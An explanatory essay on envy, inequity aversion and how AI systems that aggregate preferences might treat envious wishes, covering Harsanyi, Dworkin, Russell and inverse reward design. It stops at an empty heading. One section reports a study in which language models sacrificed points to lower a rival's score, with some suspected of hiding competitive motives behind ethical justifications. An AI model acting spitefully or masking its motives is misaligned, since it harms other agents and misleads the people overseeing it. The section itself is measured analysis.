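People often say "jealous" when they mean "envious", but we can tell the two apart by imagining different people in the same situation. Suppose Ann is upset that her friend prefers Bob to her. If she is jealous, she would mind just as much if her friend preferred somebody other than Bob. If she is envious, she would mind just as much if a different friend she also liked preferred Bob.

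Unlike envy, resentment always includes a moral complaint. In practice the two are hard to separate, because envious people tend to find a moral complaint to justify how they feel. Wirt (2026), in *Humanomics, Envy, and Social Behavior*, adds that people rarely admit to envy, because confessing to feeling inferior is painful and most cultures disapprove of envy. So if a machine asks Ann about the pool, she may say only that Bob got his money unfairly.

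Many writers distinguish benign envy, which makes people want to rise, from malicious envy, which makes them want the other person to fall. If Ann's envy is benign, a machine can satisfy it by helping her get a pool. If it is malicious, draining Bob's pool would also help satisfy it.

Some philosophers doubt that benign envy is envy. If Ann cares only about getting a pool, they would call this emulative desire. If the gap between her and Bob bothers her, they argue, some part of her must want him to lose his advantage, since that too would close the gap. Some languages have separate words for benign and malicious envy, which van de Ven, Zeelenberg and Pieters (2009) took as evidence that both are kinds of envy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Envy* replies that separate words could equally suggest two different emotions.

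The Encyclopedia also describes a "decent envier", who would not press a secret button to take away the rival's good, either out of affection or because it would be a rotten thing to do. Yet if the rival lost it anyway, the envier's pain would tend to fade, and so would some of their ambition to get it themselves. A machine that learned only from Ann's choices might never discover this kind of envy. If it also monitored her mood, it would see her cheer up when Bob's pool cracks, and it could conclude that she wants more of Bob's things to break, even though she would be appalled if it acted on that.

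### Why envy need not be a mistake

Some envy rests on false beliefs. Wirt recounts a study of a Jamaican village in 1950 and 1951, where even wealthy villagers generally believed that everyone else, including the obviously poor, had more money than they did. The sociologist Helmut Schoeck, who collected such cases, also described enviers who wrongly blame another person's success for their own lack of it. A learner that models false beliefs could discount this kind of envy. But Ann knows that Bob has a pool and that his pool doesn't stop her from having one.

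A critic can still call Ann's envy irrational. On this view, how well her life goes depends only on what she has. She is no worse off when Bob has a pool than when neither of them does, so she misjudges her situation when she is distressed by his pool, like someone who fears a harmless spider.

Whether the critic is right depends on what well-being is. If it consists of getting what one cares about, and Ann cares how she compares with Bob, then his pool makes her worse off. Theories that list what is good for people, or that exclude certain desires, usually imply that the critic is right. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson defend some envy without relying on Ann's desires. They argue that excellence contributes to a good life and is comparative by nature. A runner who wants to excel loses something when a rival gets faster, even if her own times stay the same. John Rawls similarly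 thought that when a society is so unequal that the poor lose their self-respect, their envy is "not irrational", because satisfying it would make them better off.

These arguments are about whether envy is accurate, and accurate envy can still harm the person who feels it. For a learner, it matters more that neither side attributes the problem to Ann's planning. She could know all the facts, calculate perfectly and resist every temptation, and still prefer that neither of them had a pool. The preference is part of her reward function, so correcting for her mistakes would not remove it.

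### What a machine does with Ann's envy

In a simple model, Ann's utility, which measures how well an outcome satisfies her preferences, depends on both people's well-being:

U_Ann = w_Ann + c · w_Bob

Here w_Ann and w_Bob are how well off the two of them are in themselves, leaving aside how they feel about each other. If Ann is kind, c is positive. If she is indifferent to Bob it is zero, and if she envies him it is negative. Assume that Bob cares only about himself, so that his utility is simply w_Bob. A machine that maximises the sum of their utilities then maximises

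U_Ann + U_Bob = w_Ann + (1 + c) · w_Bob

When c is −0.5, the machine gives Bob's well-being half the weight of Ann's. It still helps him when doing so doesn't make Ann worse off, but if it must choose between giving one unit to Ann and 1.8 units to Bob, it chooses Ann.

When c is −1.2, Bob's weight is −0.2. If the machine takes 10 units of well-being from him, his utility falls by 10 and Ann's rises by 12. The total rises by 2 because hurting Bob satisfies Ann more than it dissatisfies him, even though nobody's own well-being has increased.

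Mild envy from several people can also lead the machine to harm Bob, because it adds up their coefficients. If eleven neighbours each have a c of −0.1, Bob's weight is 1 − 1.1, or −0.1, and the machine does better by harming him. This can happen without anyone having a c below −1, which may seem extreme because Ann would have to care more about lowering Bob's well-being than about raising her own. People whom many others envy slightly could therefore be in more danger than someone with one bitter enemy.

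A negative c also does not necessarily mean envy, because the formula shows how much Ann's preferences count against Bob but not why. In *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*, a similar negative weight represents resentment towards someone who has done harm or means to. Sadism would also make c negative.

### Envy or fairness?

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed a formula for people who dislike unequal outcomes. For two people, it is

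U_i = x_i − α · max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β · max(x_i − x_j, 0)

Here x_i is what person i receives and x_j is what the other person receives. Each "max" equals the gap when it is positive and zero otherwise, so at most one of the two penalties applies. The number α (alpha) sets how much person i minds each unit of being behind, and β (unrelated to the β in the Boltzmann formula) sets how much they mind each unit of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. In larger groups, each person compares themselves with everyone else, and the formula averages the penalties.

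Suppose someone with an α of 0.8 must choose between two splits. In the first, they get 5 and the other person gets 10. In the second, both get 4.

- (5, 10) is worth 5 − 0.8 · 5 = 1
- (4, 4) is worth 4 − 0 = 4

They choose the equal split, which leaves them with 1 less and the other person with 6 less. An envious person would choose it because seeing the other person get 10 is painful, while someone who cares about fairness would choose it because 5 and 10 is an unfair division. The formula gives both people the same α.

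The same ambiguity affects the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Most proposers offer between 40% and 50%, and responders often reject low offers. With an α of 0.8, a responder offered $3 out of $10 would value the offer at 3 − 0.8 · 4, or −0.2, and so would prefer to get nothing. Fehr and Schmidt attribute such rejections to a dislike of inequity. Wirt attributes them to envy, because the responder would rather see the proposer get nothing than accept an inferior position.

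An observer can learn more by putting the person ahead, with a choice between 10 for them and 5 for the other person, or 8 each. If they dislike inequality enough, with a β of 0.6 for example, the unequal split is worth 10 − 0.6 · 5 = 7 to them and they choose 8 each. If they are only envious, they take the 10, since envy doesn't arise when they are ahead. But choosing the equal split doesn't prove that they care about fairness. Wirt suggests that people who are ahead may share because they pity the other person or fear the other person's envy. If they share out of fear, they should mostly stop when nobody can retaliate.

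A different test separates envy from spite. If someone who is behind pays a dollar to destroy a dollar of the other person's money, the gap doesn't change. Under the formula, they would pay only if their dollar destroyed more than (1 + α)/α dollars. With an α of 4, which Fehr and Schmidt think some people reach, the threshold is $1.25. Someone who pays a dollar to destroy 50 cents widens the gap, so they can't be doing it to narrow the gap. Fehr and Schmidt also believed that some people have a negative β and enjoy being ahead, which is pride in rank. They left these people out of the theory because such people have almost no effect on the outcomes of the experiments it was built to explain, but a machine that serves individuals would still encounter them.

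Measuring α precisely would still not determine how the machine should treat Bob. Suppose Ann has an α of 1.2 and is behind him. Her utility is 2.2 times what she gets minus 1.2 times what he gets. Adding Bob's own utility gives what he gets a total weight of −0.2, so the machine would take things away from him. Dividing Ann's utility by 2.2 changes none of her choices, but the sum would then give what Bob gets a weight of about +0.45, and the machine would help him. Ann's choices cannot show which scale is right, so the designer would have to choose one.

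### Paying to destroy other people's winnings

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, tested whether people would give up their own money to destroy someone else's. In the main experiment, 116 people, mostly students, played in groups of four, separated by screens. They won or lost money in ten rounds of betting. In every group, the two players whose surnames came first in the alphabet got more to bet with and a further gift at the end, and everyone knew this. These two then had about £11 each on average, and the other two about £6.

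Each player could now anonymously destroy any amount of the others' money, but could not take it for themselves. Depending on the session, destroying £1 cost 2p, 5p, 10p or 25p. The average player lost 48.7% of their earnings this way, and 62.5% of players destroyed some of the others' money. The researchers had expected a price of 25p to stop most of the destruction. It reduced the average amount destroyed from about £5.64 per player to £3.15, but had no clear effect on how many people took part. At that price, players spent an average of nearly 15% of their own earnings on destroying other people's.

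Most players who destroyed others' money never took more from a poorer player than from a richer one. Envy would produce this pattern, but so would a dislike of inequality. The players without gifts also targeted gift money much more than betting winnings, although a pound of either adds equally to the gap. That looks more like resentment of an unfair advantage than envy of wealth. The experiment could not separate the two cleanly, because the richest players were nearly always the ones who had received gifts. *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (Zizzo, 2000) describes a companion experiment that varied wealth and fairness separately, in which people destroyed more when the advantage came from an unfair procedure.

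Fear probably played a part too. Players with gifts also destroyed money, perhaps because they expected the others to attack them first. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo weakened this motive by carrying out only one randomly chosen player's decisions, so that player could not lose money to the others. Almost half of the players still chose to destroy money, and they eliminated about 23% of the others' earnings. This figure is hard to compare with the 48.7%, because in the original experiment three people could each reduce the same victim's earnings.

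There is also some evidence of spite. In *The pleasure of being nasty* (2009), Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh had pairs of players decide how much of each other's money to destroy. When players had no reason to fear retaliation, they destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions. Neither envy nor fairness explains this very well, since neither player started ahead. But players in a laboratory have little to do besides try the option to destroy money, so the figure may reflect curiosity more than how people treat their neighbours.

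### Relative income

The economists Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between two worlds. In the first, you earn $50,000 a year and others earn $25,000. In the second, you earn $100,000 and others earn $200,000. Prices are the same in both, so you could buy twice as much in the second. According to Harvard Magazine, 48% of the 257 staff, faculty members and students who took the survey at Harvard's School of Public Health preferred the first world, where they would earn less but have more than everyone else.

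The result is sensitive to the details of the question. In another survey, 33% chose the lower income at these amounts, and 48% did so when all four amounts were four times as large. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* concludes from its own surveys that people do not prefer high relative income at the expense of real income, and that their actual choices show this as well. Hypothetical worlds are also a poor guide to what people would do, because respondents do not have to live on the income they choose.

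In *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), Erzo Luttmer matched Americans' reports of their own happiness with average earnings in the areas where they lived. Among people with similar incomes, those with better-paid neighbours were less happy. A rise in the neighbours' earnings reduced happiness about as much as an equally large fall in a person's own income. The survey interviewed the same people twice, so Luttmer could also check that the pattern was not simply due to unhappy people moving to richer areas. The effect was stronger among people who often socialised with their neighbours, as one would expect if people were less happy because they compared themselves with their neighbours.

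Later studies in rich Western countries generally find that people are less satisfied when others earn more. Results from poorer countries are mixed, and some researchers, including Kingdon and Knight (2007), have found that people there are more satisfied when those around them earn more. This may be because in close communities a neighbour's good fortune benefits everyone, or because people are glad for each other. A machine trained on data from rich Western countries could therefore attribute envy to people who don't feel it.

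Luttmer's result also concerns how people feel. Ann can be less happy because her neighbours are rich without wanting them to be poor. She might want a raise, or a house in another street. Zizzo and Oswald's players did pay to make others poorer, but in a laboratory, with money they had won or received earlier in the same session. Nobody has shown that the people who are less happy because of rich neighbours are the ones who would choose to make others poorer.

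### What abundance cannot supply

Capable AI could make envy over many goods harmless by giving everybody enough of them. If Ann wants a pool like Bob's, the AI can build her one. But if she and Bob both want the best pool in the street, it can't satisfy them both, because only one pool can be the best.

A pool is a positional good if someone values it for being the best. However much the economy grows, only one person can have the best pool. If ten people care only about their rank, whatever moves one of them up moves someone else down, and no amount of wealth raises the average rank. *Are Positional Externalities Different?* points out that modern economic theory assumes satisfaction depends mainly on how much people have in absolute terms. Under that assumption, a richer world is better even if everyone keeps the same rank.

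Most goods lie between these extremes. Francisco Alpizar and colleagues (2005) estimated that about 45% of what people gain from a higher income comes from having more relative to others. On this estimate, if a raise that only Ann gets is worth 100 units to her, the same raise would be worth only about 55 to her if everybody got it. The other 45 would disappear even though nobody had made a mistake or done anything wrong. If Luttmer's estimate is right, hardly any of the gain would remain.

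Surveys suggest that abundance would help most with the things people compare least. According to the blog post *Mea Culpa*, Solnick and Hemenway found that people cared most about their relative position in physical attractiveness and intelligence, and least about it in holidays. In a later survey, health and safety were also among the things people compared least. If a machine cured diseases or gave everybody more free time, people would value the gain almost as much even though others shared it, but if it made every child cleverer, it might disappoint parents who wanted theirs to be cleverer than the rest.

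Rank is less scarce when people care about different rankings, since Ann can have the best garden in the street while Bob has the best pool. Writers since Aristotle have observed that people mostly envy those they see as competitors, and seldom those far above them. Preventing extreme inequality may therefore reduce envy less than Rawls supposed, and a machine that made neighbours more equal could even give them more reason to compare themselves with each other.

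### Envy-like choices by language models

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of envy, and developers increasingly have several models work together. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, for choices that resemble envy. In one game, a model chose among four pairs of scores, with its own score first and its rival's second: 5 and 7, 4 and 2, 1 and −1, or −3 and −5. The researchers then told the model whether it was ahead or behind and what the rival had supposedly chosen, and let it change its choice.

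Some models gave up points to lower a rival's score. In one conversation, a Qwen model sacrificed four points this way after its rival made an aggressive move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 always took 4 points and gave the rival 2, when they could have had one point more and the rival five more.

But the instructions described the game as a competitive evaluation, so a player who gives up a point to stay ahead may simply be trying to win. The researchers' interpretation also depends on the explanations the models gave. Mistral Small reliably made the same 4-and-2 choice as Claude and DeepSeek and justified it as fair. The researchers described Mistral as cooperative but suspected the other two of hiding competitive motives behind ethical language.

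In questionnaires adapted from psychology, the models also reported strong distress at being outperformed, with averages between 4.7 and 6.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. Ramamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that models may report emotions they do not have. The wording of the items also strongly suggests the emotion. One, for instance, asks how hard it is to bear that another model is more intelligent. The study shows that a competitive prompt can lead some models to lower a rival's score even when this leaves them worse off, which matters to anyone who has models share work. It gives no good reason to think that the models feel envy, or that they would make the same choices without the competition. Newer models have replaced most of those tested and may behave differently.

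## Whether an AI system should act on envious preferences

An AI system that maximizes everyone's total satisfaction might drain Bob's swimming pool because Ann envies him. Modeling her mistakes more accurately would not prevent this, so the system's designers have to decide whether it should give any weight to preferences like hers.

### Russell's proposal

In the simple model of Ann's utility, c is the weight she places on Bob's well-being. Russell says the machine should zero out negative-altruism preferences, which here means setting c to zero whenever it is negative. The machine then maximises w_Ann + w_Bob, so Bob's well-being keeps a weight of 1 no matter how many neighbours envy him.

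Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) is more careful. It distinguishes negative altruism from plain greed, such as taking Bob's share of a pie to eat it. Russell thinks designers may reasonably put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales of justice" against negative altruism. But for pride and envy in particular, he only raises the idea of giving them little or no weight, then lists difficulties with it.

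One difficulty is that envious feelings are so common. The economist Jeffrey Sachs told Russell about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his fields, his animals and a child in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell listed the preferences of evil individuals among the open research problems.

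A machine that gives envy no weight can still learn about it. Russell gives the example of an official who takes bribes because his salary won't pay for his children to go to university. The machine learns that he badly wants them educated, and looks for ways to help that don't make anyone else worse off. It could likewise predict that Ann will complain about the pool, and still not drain it.

### Harsanyi, Dworkin and Goodin

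Russell takes the idea of excluding envious preferences from the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1977 defended a kind of utilitarianism that measures people's good by what they prefer. Harsanyi first corrected for mistakes by counting the preferences a person would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. He then excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice as a separate step, so his exclusion of envy does not depend on envious people being confused.

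His reason, which Russell quotes, is that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help them hurt another. On this view, we count people's preferences because we wish them well. Wishing Ann well gives us a reason to help her get a pool, but not to take Bob's away, because we wish Bob well too. Harsanyi still counts Ann's wish for a pool of her own as much as anybody's.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called a preference personal if it is about what the person gets, and external if it is about what others get. He argued that the calculations behind public policy should leave out all external preferences, even kind ones. Suppose a town can build either a pool or a theatre, and some people who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their preferences, each swimmer benefits from an admirer's preference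 as well as their own, and the theatregoers lose because fewer people admire them. Harsanyi's rule of 1977 would count the admirers' preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the term "welfare preferences" for something close to Dworkin's personal preferences, and warn that these can differ both from the preferences people report and from the ones they hold all things considered.

In "Laundering Preferences" (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin asked how somebody who believes in satisfying preferences could justify ignoring some of them. One of his answers is that people already ignore some of their own, because they have preferences about which preferences to act on. They also tend to put forward the more decent ones when they have to defend them in public. If Ann is ashamed of her envy, a machine that ignores it is satisfying another of her preferences. This answer doesn't cover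 someone who is proud of their malice, so a designer would still need Harsanyi's answer for that person.

Goodin also distinguished filtering the preferences that go into a decision from filtering its outcomes, which is what legal rights do. A ban on draining other people's pools protects Bob without anyone having to examine Ann's motives. But the machine still counts her envy when it adds up preferences, so it might put off repairing his pump.

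### The argument and its first premise

The case for giving ill will no weight comes to this:

1. An AI system that serves people should promote their interests.
2. A wish for somebody else's loss gives no claim on that help.
3. The system can identify such wishes.
4. Removing them leaves the person's other preferences intact.

"Interests" can mean whatever people prefer or whatever makes their lives go well. If interests are preferences, Ann's wish to see Bob's pool drained is one of her interests, and only the second premise can exclude it. If interests are whatever makes people's lives go well, the wish is easier to exclude. A commenter on *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a forum review of Russell's book, imagines discovering that what cats truly want is to torture every other species forever. The commenter would not give that preference equal weight, because the aim is for every being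 to have a good life, not for every species to have an equal say in what those lives are like.

But Ann's envy also hurts her, and a life with less pain usually goes better. Suppose the sight of Bob's pool lowers the well-being of six neighbours by one unit each, while the pool raises Bob's by five. A machine that has set every neighbour's c to zero will still drain the pool, because the neighbours' distress is part of their own well-being. A designer who cares about happiness above all faces this problem directly. Ng (1999) allows that, even with that aim, maximising people's preferences may be best in practice in most instances, but this doesn't settle what to do when the preference and the pain both come from envy.

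Ignoring the neighbours' pain would be callous. Harsanyi's reasoning seems to justify comforting them, but not hurting Bob. The machine could plant a hedge, or help the street build a shared pool. How much the pain counts then depends on what the machine proposes to do about it, which no single weight in a sum can express. So besides giving the envious wish zero weight, the designer needs a rule about which remedies are acceptable.

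### When the envious person has a point

Someone whose bicycle has been stolen wants the thief to lose it. That is a wish for another person's loss, and it has a claim on our help, but the claim comes from owning the bicycle and would be just as strong if the owner were too good-natured to mind the theft. The second premise is therefore defensible only if it means that wanting another's loss does not by itself create a claim.

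John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), likewise argued that people who resent what others have must show that the arrangements are unjust or that somebody behaved wrongly. The imaginary parties who choose his principles of justice feel no envy, but he then checked whether a society based on those principles would provoke a destructive amount of it. He called envy excusable when inequality had deprived people of self-respect. On this view, a machine can refuse to drain Bob's pool and still treat widespread envy as evidence that the inequality needs attention.

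Harsanyi's list of preferences to exclude contains resentment, so a machine that applied it crudely would ignore the complaints of people who have been cheated. A defender can reply that the machine would exclude only the victims' hostility and would still count their losses as part of their well-being. This reply works for victims, but not for a bystander who objects to a fraud without having lost anything to it. The machine would have to assess the bystander's objection as an argument rather than weigh it as a preference.

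### Telling envy from lukewarm affection

Russell points out that somebody who cares a lot about Bob but also envies him can be hard to distinguish from somebody who cares a little and feels no envy. Suppose Ann gives Bob's well-being a weight of 0.5 out of affection, and loses 0.25 for every unit by which he is ahead of her:

U_Ann = w_Ann + 0.5 · w_Bob − 0.25 · (w_Bob − w_Ann) = 1.25 · w_Ann + 0.25 · w_Bob

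Dividing by 1.25 gives w_Ann + 0.2 · w_Bob, which also describes a second woman who has mild affection for Bob and no envy. The two women rank every outcome the same way, assuming that the first woman's pride in being ahead is as strong as her envy when she is behind. If she felt no such pride, a learner could tell them apart by watching her when she is ahead. Without her envy, the first woman would give Bob a weight of 0.5, while the second gives him 0.2, so the machine ought to treat them differently, but it can't distinguish them by their choices. A filter that looks only for a negative total would miss the first woman's envy, because her affection keeps Bob's total weight positive.

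*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) is more optimistic about separating such motives. It varied the payoffs to the chooser and the other person widely, and reports that this separated altruism from a dislike of inequality. A third of choosers placed a negative weight on the other person's payoff, far more than earlier studies had found. Among the rest, the typical chooser valued their own payoff about nine times as much as a stranger's. People also minded being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed. If these results hold up, the filter would have a lot to remove. But no range of payoffs could separate the two women above, since they have the same preferences over all payoffs. And a negative weight on a stranger's payoff shows hostility, but not whether the chooser has a reason for it.

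### What goodwill does once ill will has gone

Removing negative weights and keeping positive ones favours people with many friends. If ten friends each give Bob's well-being a weight of 0.2, his total weight is 3, including the 1 he gives himself, while somebody with no friends has a weight of 1. The machine would give Bob one unit of well-being instead of giving the friendless person 2.9.

The rule can also penalise kindness. Suppose a machine divides $100 between Bob, who gives Ann's well-being a weight of 0.5, and Ann, who envies him. Let each person's well-being be the square root of what they get, so that extra money matters less the more they have. Once the machine has zeroed out Ann's envy, it maximises

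1.5 · √(Ann's share) + √(Bob's share)

It gives Ann about $69 and Bob about $31. Ann gets more than twice as much because Bob is nice and she isn't.

Russell discusses the same effect with a selfish person in Ann's place. He says the kind person would be at peace with the outcome and would resist any transfer back, and compares him to a father with a newborn daughter. In this example, however, Bob would not resist a transfer back, because even counting his affection for Ann, the machine's division is worth about 9.7 to him and an equal one about 10.6. The machine gives Ann's welfare more weight than Bob does because it adds his concern for her to her concern for herself.

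Dworkin's rule gives them $50 each and removes the advantage of having friends. The rule would be absurd in a personal assistant, though, because if Bob asks for help choosing a present for Ann, his whole request is an external preference. Dworkin meant his rule for public policy, and it suits a system that divides things between people much better than one that helps only one of them.

Pride is harder to exclude from the preferences an AI system acts on. A runner who wants to win a race wants everyone else to lose it, and much of what people achieve in sport, art and science comes from wanting to do better than others. Russell himself says that pride and envy, especially in positive forms such as self-respect and admiration for others, may be essential to self-esteem. A coaching system that gave no weight to relative success could not account for a runner's desire to be faster than the others.

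The runner's rivals have agreed to a contest in which she tries to beat them by running faster, so a system can help her train without wronging anyone. If she would be just as happy for the favourite to break an ankle, that wish falls under Harsanyi's exclusion. Most runners would probably prefer to beat a fit rival, but some would gladly win either way. For them, the system has to judge the methods they would use to win, because their wish to come first contains both ambition and ill will.

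### Who draws the line

In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell says robots need to filter out value systems that are incompatible with the general welfare, but he worries that any limits designers impose in advance will be relative to their culture. He suggests a possible alternative based on Immanuel Kant's test, which asks what would happen if everybody acted on the same principle. If everyone's reward function gave other people's well-being negligible or negative value, nobody would obtain much reward, so such a reward function fails the test.

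People who are merely indifferent to others fail this test, along with those who hate them. The test also applies to whole reward functions, so a machine that used it might disregard Ann's wish for her own pool as well as her wish about Bob's. Harsanyi's rule is narrower and addresses the worry about envy better. Choosing either is still a moral decision by the designer.

Developers may have to make such decisions early, when they choose what to train on. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* lists human preferences among possible sources of spite in AI systems. It suggests filtering out human feedback that could select for spite, and not selecting systems by how well they do relative to others. The Center acknowledges that a less spiteful system might be easier to exploit, but doesn't think this makes the changes harmful overall. Whoever filters the feedback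 has to decide which judgments are spiteful and which are deserved criticism.

A rule that some preferences don't count is a value that somebody put into the machine. This appears to contradict Russell's account, in which the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, and *Human Compatible* calls "putting in values" exactly the mistake to avoid. But a machine that serves two people needs a built-in value anyway, because it must have some way of combining what they want. Even treating them equally, which Russell adopts as a starting point, is a moral principle that their behaviour cannot supply. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell makes the weaker claim that the robot has no interests of its own. A rule that excludes some preferences is compatible with that claim, since it protects Bob's interests.

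### A colleague's pay rise

Carla and Tom do the same job for $60,000 a year. Their manager plans to give Tom a $5,000 raise, and Carla asks her AI assistant to write a letter to stop it. It may simply pain her to earn less than Tom, or he may have taken credit for a project she did.

| Approach | If Carla is envious | If Tom took the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Serve only the user | Write the most effective letter | Write the most effective letter |
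| Add up all preferences, envy included | Write it if the satisfaction outweighs Tom's loss | The same, with Carla's loss of credit added |
| Harsanyi's exclusion | Give her wish no weight | Count her loss of credit but not her hostility |
| Dworkin's exclusion | Give her wish no weight | Give her wish no weight, but consider her complaint |
| Rawls's distinction | Refuse, but ask whether the firm's pay gaps are humiliating | Treat it as a claim of injustice that she has to support |

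*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) calls serving only the user direct alignment, and notes that it accounts for effects on other people only as far as the user is altruistic. Under social alignment, the system would also weigh the harm to Tom. This doesn't give Tom a veto, because the goal is to take proper account of harm to others, which doesn't always mean reducing it to zero. Adding up everyone's preferences would include Tom's, but also those of any colleagues who dislike him, and enough of them could turn the total against him whether or not he deserved the money.

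Carla might also have an innocent reason to oppose Tom's rise. If the manager has only $5,000 to give out, his rise uses up the money for hers. Opposing it for her own benefit is not negative altruism by Russell's definition, and even Dworkin would count her wish for the money as personal.

To apply Harsanyi's rule, the assistant would need to know how the firm sets pay, who did the work, whether the money comes from a fixed budget and what Carla would accept instead. It could ask her whether an equal rise would satisfy her. If so, it can help her ask for one, whatever her motive. If not, she may be malicious, or she may believe that Tom lied and should not profit from it. Asking her which is true is unlikely to help much, because she may sincerely mistake her envy for a moral complaint.

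The assistant can avoid much of this difficulty by examining Carla's complaint rather than her motive. It could help her set out what she did on the project, attach the evidence and ask the manager to review both salaries, while refusing to exaggerate or make anything up. The letter is justified if she is right, even if she is also envious, and Tom loses only a rise he hadn't earned. If she is wrong, she will have little evidence to attach.

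Such a letter would still give only Carla's side. Russell accepts that a machine needs some loyalty to its owner, since nobody would buy a household robot that left at once to help people in greater need. Carla may also have noticed Tom's conduct only because she envies him, and might have overlooked it in a friend. The assistant has no good way to tell from her account, but the manager can ask Tom and check the project's records before deciding.

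## How inverse reward design works and how well people design rewards

Many robots still run on a reward function that an engineer wrote by hand, although such functions are hard to get right. Writing one is a human behaviour, so a machine can interpret it like any other. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot treat the function its designer wrote, the proxy reward, as evidence about the true reward, which captures what the designer wants.

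They compare inverse reward design (IRD) with ordinary conversation. When someone says that some of the apples are red, a listener usually infers that not all of them are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". Similarly, the robot in IRD considers what other reward functions the designer could have written, and which situations the designer had in mind.

### The engineer who forgot about lava

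Alice, an engineer, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt, and writes a reward function that works well on a training map with just those two. Then the robot comes to a patch of lava. Alice's function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that maximises it drives straight through.

The reward for a route is a weighted sum:

r(ξ; w) = w · φ(ξ)

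Here ξ (xi) is the route, φ(ξ) lists its features, such as how many cells of grass it crosses, and w lists the weight of each feature. Call Alice's proxy weights w̃, the true weights w*, and the training map M̃. The central assumption of IRD is that a designer is more likely to write a proxy the better the resulting behaviour scores on the true reward in training:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)])

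The expression E[…] is the average true reward of the routes the robot would take on the training map if it followed w̃. The full formula is the Boltzmann formula again, with β setting how reliably Alice picks a good proxy. The numbers in her proxy matter only through the behaviour they cause in training.

Suppose the training map offers two routes, one across four cells of grass and one along six cells of dirt. Each cell of dirt has a reward of −1. Each cell of grass has a reward of −2 if Alice minds grass and −1 if she doesn't. The robot also considers rewards of −10, 0 and +10 for a cell of lava. This gives six candidates for the true reward function, all equally likely at first, and Alice could write any of them as her proxy. She writes the one in which grass is −2 and lava is 0, which sends the robot along the dirt.

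If Alice minds grass, the dirt route is worth −6 to her and the grass route −8. With β at 1, she would write a proxy that leads to the dirt route 88% of the time. If she doesn't mind grass, the grass route is worth −4, and she would write such a proxy only 12% of the time. So the robot becomes 88% sure that she minds grass. But the robot still gives each possible value of lava its original probability of one-third, because neither route contained lava and Alice had no chance to notice how her function treated it.

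### The term that is hard to compute

Inverting the assumption with Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate w for the true reward:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Here φ̃ stands for the average features of the robot's training behaviour under the proxy, and P(w) is the prior. The normalising term Z(w) sums exp(β · w · φ) over every proxy Alice could have written, where φ stands for the features each proxy would have produced.

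The robot needs Z(w) to learn anything about grass from Alice's proxy, because the dirt route is worth −6 whether or not she minds grass. Z(w) accounts for the fact that an Alice who doesn't mind grass could have done better with a different proxy. Most uses of Bayes' rule also involve a constant that a learner can ignore because it is the same for every hypothesis, but Z(w) differs between hypotheses. One reviewer, whose comments appear on NIPS's review page for *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), at first thought the paper had confused the two, and raised its score after the researchers explained.

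Computing Z(w) exactly is usually impossible. There may be infinitely many proxies, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one to find out what behaviour it would cause. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a limited sample of proxies, plans with each and adds up the results. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over routes:

Z(w) ≈ (∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

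This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot computes how it would have behaved in training if it had followed the proxy, then infers a reward function as if it had observed β demonstrations of that behaviour. The more reliable the designer is assumed to be, the larger β is.

### Planning for the worst case

Now suppose the robot can reach the target by a straight route across two cells of dirt and one of lava, or by a detour across eight cells of dirt.

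| Value of a lava cell | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −12 | −8 |
| 0 | −2 | −8 |
| +10 | 8 | −8 |
| Average | −2 | −8 |
| Worst case | −12 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average drives through the lava, just as if it had obeyed the proxy. Maximising expected reward over many candidates amounts to using their average weights, which discards the uncertainty that the robot went to such trouble to compute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a sample of candidates from the posterior and choose the route with the best worst case:

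ξ* = argmax over ξ of [min over sampled w of w · φ(ξ)]

This robot takes the detour. It would also detour around a pot of gold if Alice had forgotten to mention gold, a drawback the researchers acknowledge.

Another difficulty with worst-case planning is that the robot's choice can depend on which route it scores as zero, which is arbitrary because only differences between rewards mean anything. If the robot scores each route relative to the detour, the detour always gets 0 and the straight route gets −4, 6 or 16. It takes the detour, since 0 is better than the straight route's worst score of −4. If it scores each route relative to the straight one, the straight route always gets 0 and the detour gets 4, −6 or −16. The robot then drives through the lava, because 0 is better than −16.

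Of the three reference points the researchers compared, the average features from training worked best. This reference point makes the robot fall back on behaviour similar to what it would have done in training. Finding the worst case separately at each step, instead of once for the whole route, also helped, because a limited sample is more likely to contain some candidate that is pessimistic about each kind of terrain than a single candidate that is pessimistic about all of them.

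So the robot's caution about lava comes from its prior and its planner. Alice's proxy reward reduces its uncertainty about dirt and grass. If the robot were as unsure about those as it is about lava, it would have no safe route.

### The Lavaland experiments

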